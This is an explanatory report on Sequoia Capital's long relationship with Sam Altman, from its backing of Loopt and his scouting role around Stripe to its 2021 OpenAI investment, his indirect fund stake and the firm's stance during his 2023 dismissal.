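# Sequoia Capital and Sam Altman, from Loopt to OpenAI

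## Sequoia's investment in Loopt, Altman's first company

Sequoia Capital is a venture capital firm in Menlo Park, California, that invests other people's money in young private companies in return for shares. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Sequoia first backed Altman when he was about twenty and building a phone app named Loopt, and it has owned part of OpenAI since 2021. The question here is how much a firm's early backing of a founder explains its later dealings with him. Early backing gives a firm years of close acquaintance with the founder and perhaps a claim on his goodwill. But a firm that backs hundreds of startups will have met many people who later become important, and it will want shares in their companies for the same reasons as other investors. Judging which explanation fits better requires knowing how Sequoia and Altman dealt with each other at Loopt,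 including what Sequoia did when the company got into trouble.

### Venture funds, Sequoia and Y Combinator

A venture firm raises money in separate funds. The outside investors in a fund, called limited partners, are typically pension funds, endowments and wealthy families. They supply the money, and the firm's partners choose the investments in return for a yearly fee and a share of any profit. Each fund has its own limited partners, so a gain in one fund does not offset a loss in another.

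Startups sell shares in funding rounds, and the share price implies a valuation for the whole company. If investors pay $5 million for a fifth of the shares, the valuation is $25 million. Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which lets them recover their money before founders and staff receive anything if the company is sold. The firm that leads a round often takes a seat on the board, which hires and fires the chief executive. Most startups return little, so a fund depends on a few very large successes, and partners work hard to stay on good terms with founders who might produce one.

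Sequoia, founded in 1972, was an early investor in Apple and Google. Michael Moritz led it during the Loopt years. The Information reported that Roelof Botha, a later leader, stepped down in November 2025. These changes in leadership matter to any argument about loyalty, because the partners who knew Altman at twenty may not be the ones who dealt with him later.

Y Combinator is a programme that gives very young startups small amounts of money and a lot of advice. Paul Graham and Jessica Livingston started it with two colleagues in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2005. Loopt was one of the eight companies in its first group. Sequoia later invested in Y Combinator too.

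### How Loopt raised its money

Loopt showed people on a map where their friends were. According to Deepa Seetharaman's Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets* (2023), Altman was a 19-year-old Stanford sophomore when he held up a flip phone at a campus event in 2005 and said that all mobile phones would soon have GPS. He asked who wanted to help him work out what to do with it.

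Altman gave a more modest account on The Social Radars, a podcast that Livingston hosts with Carolynn Levy, who had been his lawyer in the Loopt years. He said Loopt was "barely" a company and would have stayed a dorm-room project without Y Combinator. He flew overnight to Cambridge for a 40-minute interview, and Graham called that evening to offer him funding. Altman cancelled a summer internship at Goldman Sachs. He expected the project to fail and thought he would return to Stanford after an enjoyable summer.

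Patrick Chung, who had just joined the venture firm New Enterprise Associates (NEA), met Altman while judging an entrepreneurship competition. Seetharaman reported that NEA and Sequoia together offered Altman and his co-founders $5 million. Altman left Stanford. The date of this first round is uncertain. Livingston lists raising money from Sequoia among the things Altman did in "2005 and 2006", and one date given for the round is September 2006.

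StartupIntros' *Series B funding round for Loopt raising $12M in July 2007* (2007), an entry in an online database, lists Loopt's second round as $12 million and its total over two rounds as $17 million. The Next Web (2012), citing the database CrunchBase, gave the same total when Loopt was sold. A figure of $8.25 million for the second round also circulates, but adding it to a first round of $5 million does not give $17 million. Such databases can miss money that a company never announced. Global Venturing's *Green Dot catches Loopt* lists a third venture firm, Maverick Capital, among the backers, without a date or a sum. StartupIntros gives no valuation for Loopt.

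Greg McAdoo, the partner who also led Sequoia's investment in Y Combinator, represented the firm on Loopt's board. He very probably led the Loopt investment too, since the partner who makes an investment normally takes the board seat. Moritz advised Altman personally. According to the *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2012) of Green Dot, the prepaid-card company that eventually bought Loopt, Sequoia's funds held about 10.8 million preferred shares in Loopt, or 25.4% of all Loopt stock. That stake and the board seat would have given Sequoia strong influence over the company, but not, by themselves, control of it.

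### The carriers and the complaints

Loopt's first difficulty was that it could not reach its users directly. Before app stores, mobile carriers largely decided what software ran on the phones they sold, and they controlled access to a phone's location. Loopt therefore needed a deal with a carrier before that carrier's customers could use it. This would be awkward for any startup, but it was worse for an app meant for finding friends, because a user's friends may well be on another network. Altman spent much of his time trying to win over carriers. Livingston remembers him meeting the chief executive of a carrier in the Midwest before he was old enough to rent a car.

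Levy, who used to attend Loopt's board meetings, recalled on The Social Radars how dull the updates on the carriers were and how stressed Altman looked while he listened. Altman replied that he had been both stressed and "incredibly bored". He learned never again to build a company that had to sell to a few other companies with "total control over your destiny". He also said that Loopt had taught him a lot about vertical integration, which means owning the successive stages of a business instead of relying on other firms for them.

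The carriers cannot be the whole explanation, though. In 2008 Apple opened its App Store, which let iPhone owners install Loopt without going through a carrier's software menu, and Altman demonstrated the app on stage at the launch. Yet nearly four years later Loopt still had "only a relatively modest user base", according to MIT Technology Review's *Money for the Masses* (2012). Altman was also speaking to two old friends, one of whom had helped fund the company, and neither pressed him on other causes.

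Seetharaman reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that a group of Loopt's senior staff twice urged the board to dismiss Altman as chief executive over what they described as deceptive and chaotic behaviour. They complained that he neglected Loopt's main work for side projects, at one point moving engineers onto a dating app. They also told the board that he sometimes failed to tell the truth, occasionally about things so small that one person compared them to paper cuts. At one stage they threatened to leave unless he went. The board kept him, with the support of investors at Sequoia, and he ran the company until its sale.

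Altman does not recall complaints beyond the normal annual CEO review, according to people familiar with his thinking. Mark Jacobstein, Loopt's chief operating officer, was ambivalent. He said that when Altman imagines something to be true, it more or less becomes true in his head, which is an extraordinary asset in an ambitious founder but can also make people uncomfortable. Chung stood by his bet on "an intensely focused and brilliant person".

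This is the most direct evidence of Sequoia taking Altman's side in a dispute, but the critics are anonymous and were recalling events from more than a decade earlier. The article appeared a month after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Altman, and it presents the Loopt episode as part of his record of surviving such crises. Neither McAdoo nor Moritz explains the decision in the article. Investors with no personal fondness for Altman could have made the same choice, because a board that removes the founder of a small, struggling company loses the person who holds the carrier relationships and raises the money, and may well end up with nothing to sell. If the account is right, Sequoia had reason to know of serious complaints about Altman's candour long before it bought shares in OpenAI.

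### The sale to Green Dot

By 2012 Loopt was struggling to find a buyer. Moritz "helped engineer" the sale to Green Dot, Seetharaman wrote. Alexis Ohanian's *Loopt (YC S05) acquired by Green Dot for $43.4M* (2012), published on Y Combinator's website on 9 March, reported that Loopt's products would shut down and its 30 employees would become Green Dot's mobile development team in Silicon Valley. Altman presented the deal as a chance to link location to payments.

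Loopt's owners received less than the headline price. When the purchase was complete, Green Dot (2012) announced that it had paid about $43 million in cash and retention incentives "in exchange for all shares". Its quarterly report, *2012-09-30 Form 10-Q* (2012), lists about $33.6 million in cash for the shares and a separate commitment of $9.8 million to keep the staff who joined Green Dot. The report also gives the cost of the purchase as $33.4 million after subtracting Loopt's own cash. The difference suggests that Loopt had only about $200,000 in cash, which would explain why it needed a buyer.

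Sequoia was on both sides of this sale. According to Sequoia Capital's web page *Green Dot*, the firm invested in Green Dot in 2003, with Moritz as the responsible partner. In 2012 Moritz sat on Green Dot's board and McAdoo sat on Loopt's. Sequoia's funds held 51.7% of the votes at Green Dot until December 2011, when they exchanged most of their shares for non-voting shares because Green Dot was buying a bank and Sequoia had promised the Federal Reserve to reduce its voting power. By the end of March 2012 the funds had 5.3% of the votes.

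*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (2026), an unsigned summary of an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for The New Yorker, describes the sale as partly an arrangement to help Altman save face. This is plausible because Sequoia had invested in Loopt and also had a partner on the buyer's board, who could have helped secure a deal that Loopt would not otherwise have got. Selling the company for $43 million would also have looked much better for Altman than closing it.

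Sequoia's position on both sides of the deal does not show that Green Dot overpaid or that Moritz forced the purchase through. Green Dot disclosed Sequoia's interest to its shareholders. Its written policy required its audit committee, three directors who did not include Moritz, to review deals of this kind, but the disclosure about Loopt omits how the committee voted and whether Moritz stood aside. Venture firms commonly place a weak company with a stronger one from the same portfolio, even when they have no special affection for the founder.

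Sequoia's stakes in the two companies also make it less likely that it used Green Dot to rescue its own money. Sequoia owned just under 24% of Green Dot, counting its non-voting shares, which still carried a claim on profits. Its share of the payment to Loopt's stockholders was about 23.8%. So for every extra dollar that Green Dot paid for Loopt's shares, Sequoia's funds would have gained about 24 cents as sellers and lost about 24 cents as part-owners of the buyer. The firm as a whole would have gained almost no cash from a generous price, though some limited partners could still have done better than others, since the funds that held Loopt may not have been the four that held Green Dot. Any benefit to the firm lay in Altman's goodwill and in its reputation among founders.

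Sequoia's return on Loopt is not public because the amount it invested is not. Its proceeds can be estimated at about $8 million (23.8% of $33.6 million). If Loopt raised only $17 million, Sequoia lost money only if it supplied nearly half of that. At least two other venture firms and Y Combinator also invested, so a small gain is more likely than a loss, though any unrecorded later round would change the estimate. Either result was minor for Sequoia, whose holding in Green Dot alone was worth roughly $315 million at the December 2011 share price.

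Altman went to Green Dot with Loopt. He served as Green Dot's chief technology officer and later joined its board, according to IDR's short biography *Sam Altman*. He had learned at Loopt that his real talent was for investing and spotting trends, according to the summary of *Silicon Valley Kingmaker*, a podcast interview with his biographer Keach Hagey. He had already begun investing Sequoia's money as a scout for the firm while he was still running Loopt.

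## Altman's work as a Sequoia scout and the Stripe investment

A scout makes small early investments with a venture firm's money and keeps part of any gain. Altman's scouting is most often linked to Stripe, the online payments company founded by the Irish brothers Patrick and John Collison. If Altman brought Sequoia into Stripe, he had repaid the firm's early support many times over before OpenAI existed.

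### How the scout programme works

Roelof Botha, who helped conceive the scout programme, explained it in *Sequoia's Roelof Botha*, an October 2025 interview on the All-In podcast. Newer founders often sought advice from founders already running startups, most of whom had no money of their own to invest in the newcomers. Sequoia would supply the money and hoped for introductions to the companies in return. VC Beast, an industry newsletter, says Sequoia also started the programme because it had realised it was missing breakout companies such as Twitter. The newsletter dates the launch to 2009, while Botha dates it to 2010.

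Sequoia recruits scouts by invitation only. Most were entrepreneurs whose startups the firm had funded, according to *25K Becomes $110 Million In 5 Years* (2015), a blog post of extracts from a Wall Street Journal report. Altman, who was still running Loopt, fit this pattern. Such people know what Sequoia looks for and will recommend the firm to other founders. In 2015 a new scout could invest about $100,000 a year and usually put about $30,000 into each company. Lewin (2020), in *Sequoia's scouts in Europe*, described a smaller allowance of $100,000 over about two years, drawn from a dedicated $180 million fund.

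Scouts choose which companies to invest in. Mike Vernal, the partner who ran the programme in 2020, told Lewin that scouts technically discuss every investment with Sequoia, but that the firm mostly uses the conversation to give feedback. Sequoia rules out only a few areas, such as narcotics.

Sequoia made the investments through companies with uninformative names, such as Dragonsteed LLC, to hide them from rival firms. VentureBeat reported that in the early years scouts often didn't tell startups where the money came from until the transfer had gone through. Some founders liked the secrecy because they worried about taking a large firm's money too early. If a famous firm holds a small stake and then declines to invest again, other investors may suspect that something is wrong. Alfred Lin, a Sequoia partner, explained the firm's own discretion by saying, "We didn't want people banging on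 our doors." By 2015 the firm said it told scouts to disclose whose money they were investing.

### How Sequoia and its scouts divide a gain

Botha told the Journal that the scout and Sequoia's limited partners share the vast majority of any gain, while other scouts and Sequoia's own partners get small pieces. According to VC Beast, 45% goes to the scout, 5% to a pool for all the scouts and 50% to Sequoia.

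In the programme's best-known success, the investor Jason Calacanis put $25,000 of Sequoia's money into Uber. By November 2015 the stake was worth roughly $110 million, according to Fortune (2015). If Sequoia had sold at that price and used VC Beast's split, Calacanis would have received about $49.5 million and the scouts' pool about $5.5 million. The remaining $55 million would have gone to Sequoia's side, mostly to its limited partners if Botha's description is right.

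Superscout, a website about scout programmes, gives a much less generous formula, in which the scout receives 10–20% of the firm's share of the profit. Venture firms commonly keep about 20% of profits, which on Uber would be $22 million. Calacanis would then have received between $2.2 million and $4.4 million, and Sequoia's partners at least four times as much. That is hard to reconcile with Botha's account, so VC Beast's split is more believable, though the terms may have changed.

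Sequoia also gets an early look at companies it may want to fund on a larger scale. The Journal's report quoted a comparison of scouts to "little satellites" that pick up signals across Silicon Valley. VentureBeat reported that dozens of scouts had backed more than 100 companies and that a minority of these later raised a Series A, usually a startup's first large funding round, from Sequoia itself. Sequoia learned of Thumbtack, a website for hiring local tradespeople, through a scout. By 2017 at least nine other venture firms had started scout programmes, according to *Scout Programs Spread In Silicon Valley* (Geron, 2017).

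Accounts differ on whether the scouts' small investments were profitable. A podcast episode listed on Chartable, recorded nearly ten years after the programme began, described the programme as a "loss leader" that had earned Sequoia goodwill and contacts but poor returns. Botha said in 2025 that the fund behind the first group of scouts had reached 26 times its original value. Both could be right, because Botha was speaking several years later and about one fund, which had held early shares in both Uber and Stripe. One or two successful companies can produce such a multiple even if most of a fund's other small investments fail.

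### Altman's stake in Stripe

Altman knew Patrick Collison before Stripe existed. In Stripe's *A conversation with Sam Altman*, recorded on stage in April 2026, Collison said they had known each other for 18 or 19 years, which means they met in about 2007 or 2008. He introduced Altman as "maybe Stripe's second or third investor" but did not mention a sum or a share. Press accounts commonly put the investment at $15,000 for 2% of the company, in 2009. That price would have valued Stripe at $750,000.

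Whether the money was Altman's or Sequoia's is less clear. Botha's remarks on All-In are the best evidence that it was Sequoia's. He said that Altman was in the first group of scouts and "helped with an investment" in Stripe. He had just told Calacanis, in almost the same words, that Calacanis had helped with Uber. The Uber investment was made with scout money, so Botha probably meant that the Stripe one was too. Lewin also names Altman as a scout and Stripe as a scout investment, but does not say that Altman made it.

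Altman probably invested in Stripe as a scout, and he may have added money of his own. Botha recalled that the scout programme began in 2010, in which case Altman could not have used its money if he invested in 2009. But Botha was speaking off the cuff about events some fifteen years earlier, and VC Beast dates the programme to 2009, which would remove the conflict. Collison's description of Altman as an investor does not settle whether the money was Sequoia's, because a founder might well think of the scout, and not Sequoia, as his backer.

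Whether Altman bought the Stripe shares with his own money or as a scout affects what Sequoia owed him. Telling Sequoia about the company would have been a favour if he had used his own money, but a scout would have been expected to do so in return for the money and large share of the gain that Sequoia had already given him. In that case, Sequoia's limited partners would also have owned a small part of Stripe, through the scout fund, before the firm made any larger investment.

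### Did Altman's scouting lead Sequoia to Stripe?

TechCrunch has credited Altman with introducing Sequoia to Stripe. Sifted, a news site that covers European startups, names Stripe as the most notable company Sequoia found through its scout programme. The timing makes this plausible. Sequoia became involved before Stripe had processed its first transaction, according to Sourcery's *Sequoia Launches 2 New Early Stage Funds*. A company at that stage has no sales figures to attract investors, so a venture firm usually hears of it from someone who knows the founders. Altman knew Stripe's founders, had a stake in the company and had an arrangement with Sequoia designed to produce such introductions.

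Altman was not the only person who could have introduced Stripe to Sequoia. Paul Graham of Y Combinator had noticed Patrick Collison early and invited him to the United States, according to a friend's recollection that the host read out on The Tim Ferriss Show (2018). Altman recalled on The Social Radars that Graham cited the Collisons as an example when explaining that many of Y Combinator's best companies came from founders it already knew. As an investor in Y Combinator, Sequoia also had its own direct connection to the programme.

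The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk also invested in Stripe's 2011 seed round. Botha had worked with Thiel and Musk at PayPal, where he was chief financial officer, and could have heard about Stripe from either of them, though there is no evidence that he did. Still, a firm with Sequoia's contacts would very likely have heard of Stripe before long.

Altman's connection to Stripe also came partly through Y Combinator. He kept advising its startups after his own time there, which is probably how he came to know Collison. The scout programme gave him money to invest in someone he already knew, and a reason to tell Sequoia about the investment, more than it helped him discover Stripe.

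Altman could get the Collisons a hearing at Sequoia, but his introduction could not secure the investment. Botha said on All-In that Sequoia invests only if every partner involved in the decision agrees, so Stripe itself still had to convince each of them.

Sequoia therefore probably came to Stripe early through Altman, but there is little evidence that it would otherwise have missed the company. Altman probably helped Sequoia invest sooner, which can be worth a great deal because shares in a successful startup tend to cost much more with each funding round.

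### What Stripe became worth to Sequoia

Stripe is still private, so its shares have no daily market price. McKendrick (2026), in *Why I invested in Stripe at a ~$100 billion valuation*, gives the price one private investor paid. Stripe may be worth more now. TBPN Digest's *Stripe Collison brothers reveal 34% growth, tender offer* (2026) reported in February that the company had grown by 34% in 2025 and was arranging a tender offer, in which employees and other holders sell existing shares to investors.

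Altman reportedly bought 2% of Stripe for $15,000. That share will have shrunk, because a company issues new shares each time it raises money. If later rounds reduced it to 1% and nobody sold any of it, it would be worth $1 billion at a Stripe valuation of $100 billion. If the money was Sequoia's and VC Beast's split applied, about $450 million would belong to Altman, $50 million to the scouts' pool and $500 million to Sequoia's side. The 1% figure is an assumption, but the example shows how even a scout's small investment could end up worth far more than the roughly $8 million that Sequoia received for Loopt.

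Sequoia's main investment in Stripe is separate from the scout's stake and sits in a fund named Venture XIII, which Botha said had grown to more than 20 times its original value. The fund also held Square (another payments company, now Block) and the database company MongoDB, so Stripe does not account for all of that gain. Sequoia valued its relationship with Stripe enough that it later gave up its investment in Finix, a competitor.

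### Altman's years at Y Combinator

Altman became a part-time partner at Y Combinator in 2011 and its president in 2014. Jessica Livingston recalled on The Social Radars that Y Combinator regularly put him in charge of advising its startups on how to raise money even before he had a formal position. For at least part of that time he was also a Sequoia scout, so founders who asked him for advice on choosing investors were talking to someone who had Sequoia's money to invest and stood to gain if the investment did well. Nothing on record shows that he steered them towards Sequoia, but it was convenient for the firm that he held both roles.

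Altman said that as president of Y Combinator he spent "a shocking amount" of his time fighting startups' investors on the founders' behalf, and that he could sense how much those investors disliked him for it. They usually gave way, because an investor who treated one startup badly risked losing the goodwill of every founder in Y Combinator. Altman was speaking of investors in general and did not accuse Sequoia of anything.

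He also began recruiting companies for the programme himself. One was Helion, which he chose after visiting every private nuclear fusion company he could find. By then he had influence over many new startups, so Sequoia had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with him, regardless of what its partners remembered about Loopt.

Stripe also supplied one of his co-founders when he helped to start OpenAI in 2015. Greg Brockman had been one of its earliest employees.

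## Whether the earlier ties got Sequoia into OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. Donations paid for its early work. Musk gave about $38 million of the $1 billion he had pledged and Altman gave $3.75 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), a report from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk left the board in 2018, and Altman testified that this raised questions about how OpenAI would fund itself. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and Altman became its full-time chief executive. Sequoia was not among the first investors and dates its partnership with OpenAI to 2021.

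### What Sequoia bought in 2021

OpenAI's valuation was about $14 billion when Sequoia invested, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia*, which retells a TechCrunch report. Neither company has published how much Sequoia paid.

Sequoia probably bought existing shares. TenderOffer.co's *ChatGPT Parent OpenAI Has Doubled in Value Since 2021 With Microsoft Deal* (2023), an automated summary of a Markets Insider article, mentions a 2021 tender offer at a valuation of about $14 billion, which matches the year and valuation of Sequoia's investment. But the summary doesn't name the buyers, and OpenAI could have sold new shares at the same price that year.

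A company may welcome any investor who will pay in a funding round, because it receives the money. It receives none from a tender offer, though it usually still approves the buyers. If Sequoia bought its shares in the tender offer, OpenAI's need for money does not explain why it let the firm in, and Sequoia's standing with Altman could have counted for more.

Sequoia names four partners as responsible for its investment in OpenAI: Alfred Lin, James Flynn, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang. It does not say which of them led it. Neither Greg McAdoo, who sat on Loopt's board, nor Michael Moritz, who advised Altman in those years, is on the list. Sequoia Capital's *Alfred Lin* classes OpenAI as a growth investment, meaning that Sequoia invested after the company's early stages.

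### Later rounds and the value of an early share

Sequoia kept buying OpenAI shares. In late 2023 OpenAI planned a sale of existing shares, and GZERO Media's *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale* names Sequoia, Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures among the firms leading it, at a hoped-for valuation of $86 billion. Sequoia also joined the 2024 round that valued OpenAI at $157 billion, according to All Global News. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* reported in February 2026 that the firm had taken part in several rounds since 2021.

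The latest round opened in the autumn of 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026), citing Bloomberg, lists Sequoia, SoftBank, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz among the investors, but gives no amount for any of them.

OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion and lowered it to $1.25 trillion after investors objected, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026). Two investors told Reuters that the first figure was $1.5 trillion. Ehsan's *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed the $1.25 trillion valuation but denied that the higher figure had ever come from the company. Investors had paid in about $11 billion at that valuation by 6 November. The rest of the $20 billion round was still open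 on 2 December, according to Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026).

At that price, $1 million invested at a $14 billion valuation would have grown about 89-fold ($1.25 trillion divided by $14 billion), to roughly $89 million, before dilution. OpenAI has issued many new shares, however. In March 2026 alone it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money, which cut every earlier holder's percentage by about a seventh. That round alone reduces the $89 million to about $77 million, and other share issues reduce it further. The true figure also depends on how OpenAI converted its early investors' holdings, whose profits it had originally capped, when it restructured its for-profit business in October 2025.

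Even so, OpenAI's scale is very different from Loopt's. Ignoring dilution, about $90,000 of OpenAI shares bought in 2021 would now be worth roughly $8 million, as much as Sequoia received for its quarter of Loopt.

### How Sequoia got in

By 2021 Sequoia had known Altman for about fifteen years, through Loopt, his work as a scout and Stripe. Roelof Botha, who had helped to create the scout programme, was still at Sequoia. Lin was connected to those years through Moritz, who had been his investor at LinkExchange and Zappos and whom he describes as a mentor. Altman would surely have answered a call from any of these people. If more firms wanted OpenAI's shares than could get them, the company had reason to prefer an investor it already knew.

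Sequoia was also linked to OpenAI through Y Combinator, in which it had invested. The technology blogger John Gruber (2026) notes that YC Research, an offshoot of Y Combinator, seeded OpenAI in 2016, while Altman was running Y Combinator. Sequoia therefore had several ways to hear about OpenAI from insiders well before 2021.

All this shows that the ties could have helped, but not that they did. The best first-hand account of the deal comes from Huang, who joined Sequoia years after the sale of Loopt. In *Sonya Huang*, her profile on Sequoia's website, she writes that she met the OpenAI team more than a year before ChatGPT launched, which puts the meeting in 2021 or earlier. She was persuaded by the idea that the transformer, the type of neural network behind OpenAI's language models, would keep improving as OpenAI made it larger and trained it on more data. She says it became clear in "our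 first meeting with Sam" that this was "equivalent to the discovery of fire for the modern world".

Huang does not mention Loopt, Stripe or anyone who introduced her. The omission is weak evidence, because she wrote the profile for founders who might want her as an investor and so had more reason to describe her own judgement than her colleagues' contacts. She also wrote it after OpenAI had become very valuable, when a bet on scaling looked much more obvious than it had in 2021. Her account explains why Sequoia wanted the shares but not why OpenAI was willing to let Sequoia have them, and Lin, Grady and Altman do not appear to have explained that in public either.

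The timing is evidence against the idea that the earlier ties got Sequoia into OpenAI. Sequoia invested six years after OpenAI's founding and two years after the company began taking investors' money. According to Fortune (2026), Vinod Khosla's firm had invested $50 million earlier, when OpenAI needed money after Musk had balked at providing it. Khosla's investment valued OpenAI at $1 billion, a fourteenth of the valuation at which Sequoia later bought. If knowing Altman since his student days gave Sequoia privileged access, it is odd that the firm missed the cheaper round.

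But Sequoia may have had the chance to invest earlier and turned it down. In 2019 OpenAI was a research laboratory controlled by a nonprofit, with a cap on what investors could earn and no product to sell. Many venture firms would have declined to invest, however well they knew its chief executive. If Sequoia did decline, its late entry would reflect a lack of interest and would not be evidence about whether it had access.

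Sequoia also had a clear reason to become more interested in OpenAI between 2019 and 2021. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which was much larger and much more capable than its earlier language models. This was strong evidence for the idea that later convinced Huang. Sequoia's acquaintance with Altman hardly changed in those two years, so the technical results explain the timing of the purchase better than the friendship does.

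Other investors got in without Sequoia's history with Altman. Neither Khosla's firm nor Thrive, which helped lead the 2023 share sale, is among Loopt's recorded backers. By 2026 OpenAI was taking money from SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the asset manager T. Rowe Price. The later rounds are poor evidence about how OpenAI chose investors in 2021, though, because it later needed so much money that it could hardly be selective.

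NEA is a more useful comparison because it invested in Loopt alongside Sequoia and had an equally early claim on Altman's goodwill. Yet neither GZERO Media nor 杨 names it among OpenAI's investors. If backing Loopt had been enough to get a firm into OpenAI, NEA should have had the same opportunity. The comparison is imperfect, since NEA may never have asked to invest and did not share Sequoia's later dealings with Altman over Stripe and Y Combinator.

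The ties probably made it easier for Sequoia to get a meeting and be taken seriously as a buyer, but they are much less likely to have been necessary. By 2021 Sequoia was one of the best-known venture firms in the world and could have reached the chief executive of almost any private technology company. Its name was also useful to a young company that wanted to attract other investors. A firm with the same reputation and no history with Altman would very likely have got a meeting too, though perhaps not as many shares.

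### Altman's interest in a Sequoia fund

Altman had also invested in a Sequoia fund that owned part of OpenAI. He disclosed this in a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss and said that he had since sold the interest.

The disclosure drew attention because Altman had often said he owned no part of the company. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, he said he had no equity in OpenAI and was doing the job because he loved it. The following month, Fortune (2023) reported, he told a Bloomberg conference that he had no stake beyond an "immaterial" part through Y Combinator. At a New York Times event in December 2024, the same month as the Weiss interview, he again said he had no equity.

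Altman said in a May 2024 podcast interview that he had gone without equity in OpenAI so that he would qualify as an independent director. OpenAI's rules required a majority of its nonprofit board to be independent, and directors with equity did not count as independent.

Critics had questioned the claim before the Sequoia interest came to light. Gruber quotes Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who had testified at the same Senate hearing, as writing in December 2023 that "I have no equity in OpenAI" was only half the truth. Marcus argued that Altman should have disclosed that he owned part of Y Combinator, which owned part of OpenAI. By then, Altman had mentioned the Y Combinator interest publicly at the Bloomberg conference.

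OpenAI's spokesperson, Kayla Wood, told TechCrunch that Altman had never owned any of OpenAI directly. She described his holding as "less than a fraction of a percent" of a general Sequoia fund with a broad portfolio, and said he "later learned" that the fund had minimal exposure to OpenAI. He no longer had any commitments to the fund.

Much of this is plausible, since limited partners often learn of a fund's investments only from the firm's reports. But Altman was running OpenAI when Sequoia bought its shares, so he must have known very early that Sequoia was an investor. He could have learned later which Sequoia fund held the shares, and that he had money in it. Someone with an interest in any Sequoia fund might have thought to check.

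The amount was probably small. If Altman owned 0.1% of a fund that had put $100 million into OpenAI at a $14 billion valuation, his share of the investment would have been $100,000. Since he sold before the end of 2024, when OpenAI's highest valuation was $157 billion, that share could have grown to about $1.1 million at most, before fees and dilution. The 0.1% and the $100 million are invented, but they show that a holding of the size Wood described would have been minor compared with what Altman stood to gain from Stripe. It is hard to believe that he let Sequoia into OpenAI for so small a gain.

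The holding therefore matters more for Altman's candour than for Sequoia's access. His statement to the Senate was accurate if equity means shares held in his own name, but a listener would reasonably have taken it to mean that he had no financial interest in the company. OpenAI went further on its website and described the Y Combinator holding as his "only interest" in OpenAI, according to All Global News. That was correct only if he had already sold his stake in the Sequoia fund when OpenAI published it.

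Altman still holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. He confirmed this in court in May 2026, Bloomberg reported, while Musk's lawyer pressed him on whether he was trustworthy. Altman called the interest "immaterial" in 2023, but it may be less so now. OpenAI's valuation has risen about 43-fold since the start of that year, when it was about $29 billion. Even a thousandth of the company would now be worth $1.25 billion, although only part of whatever Y Combinator holds would belong to Altman.

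Altman has not disclosed when he invested in the Sequoia fund or how much he put in, when he learned that it held OpenAI shares, or when he sold and for how much. Sequoia does not have to disclose these details either, since venture firms are not required to name their limited partners. The date he joined the fund would be the most informative. If he joined before 2021, he was already a Sequoia investor when OpenAI let the firm buy in, and their business relationship had never really lapsed after Loopt. If he joined later, his holding has no bearing on how Sequoia got in.

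Settling whether the earlier ties got Sequoia into OpenAI would take private records from the 2021 sale. A list of the firms that asked for shares, with the amount each received, would show whether Sequoia did better than others willing to pay the same price. Messages from before Huang's first meeting with Altman would show who arranged it. The old ties had a direct part in the deal if Moritz or Botha arranged that meeting, but very little if OpenAI was approaching several growth investors at once and Sequoia was one of them.

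## Whether the earlier ties made Sequoia loyal to Altman and OpenAI

Sequoia supported Altman at Loopt when senior staff wanted him out, and again in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed him. It has since bought shares in three of OpenAI's rivals. A firm that liked Altman and wanted to make money could have done all of this, so the test of Sequoia's loyalty is what it has been willing to give up for him. Support that also protects an investor's own shares is weak evidence of loyalty, much weaker than turning down a promising investment for Altman's sake would be.

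### The week of Altman's dismissal

The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. Sequoia had no vote this time, because no investor had a seat on OpenAI's nonprofit board.

Alfred Lin, one of the Sequoia partners responsible for the OpenAI investment, said publicly that he would back Altman's next company. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO* reported that Altman was considering a return but had also discussed a new venture that would hire former OpenAI employees.

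Sequoia was also privately in touch with Altman and supported him and Brockman, according to Newsio's *OpenAI investors push to bring Altman back as CEO* (2023), a repost of a CNBC story. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Investors Trying To Reinstate Sam Altman As CEO*, citing the same CNBC source, adds that the firm was willing to support whatever the two men chose.

Other investors did more than Sequoia to get Altman back. CNBC and Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return*, both named Microsoft, Tiger Global and Thrive Capital as part of the effort to reinstate him. After Microsoft offered Altman a job, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* reported that Thrive, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global were still trying. Sequoia may have helped quietly, but none of these accounts names it as an organiser. Fortune (2023) reported that some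 venture firms, which it did not name, were exploring legal action against the board. It listed Sequoia among the investors with money at risk.

Lin's pledge is the best evidence of loyalty from that week. Beltran (2023) reported in *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back* that the firms pressing for Altman's return wanted him back at OpenAI, where they owned shares they feared might become worthless. Lin, by contrast, offered to follow him elsewhere, and a new company under Altman would have damaged Sequoia's own holding in OpenAI.

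But Sequoia gave up nothing when Lin made the pledge. If Altman had left for good and taken much of the staff with him, the OpenAI shares would have lost most of their value whatever Sequoia did, and an early stake in his new company would have been a good way to make up the loss. The public offer of money also put pressure on the board by making a mass departure more believable. Almost any large venture firm would have wanted to fund Altman that weekend. Thrive and Khosla appear to have worked harder for his return than Sequoia did, though neither had Sequoia's long history with him.

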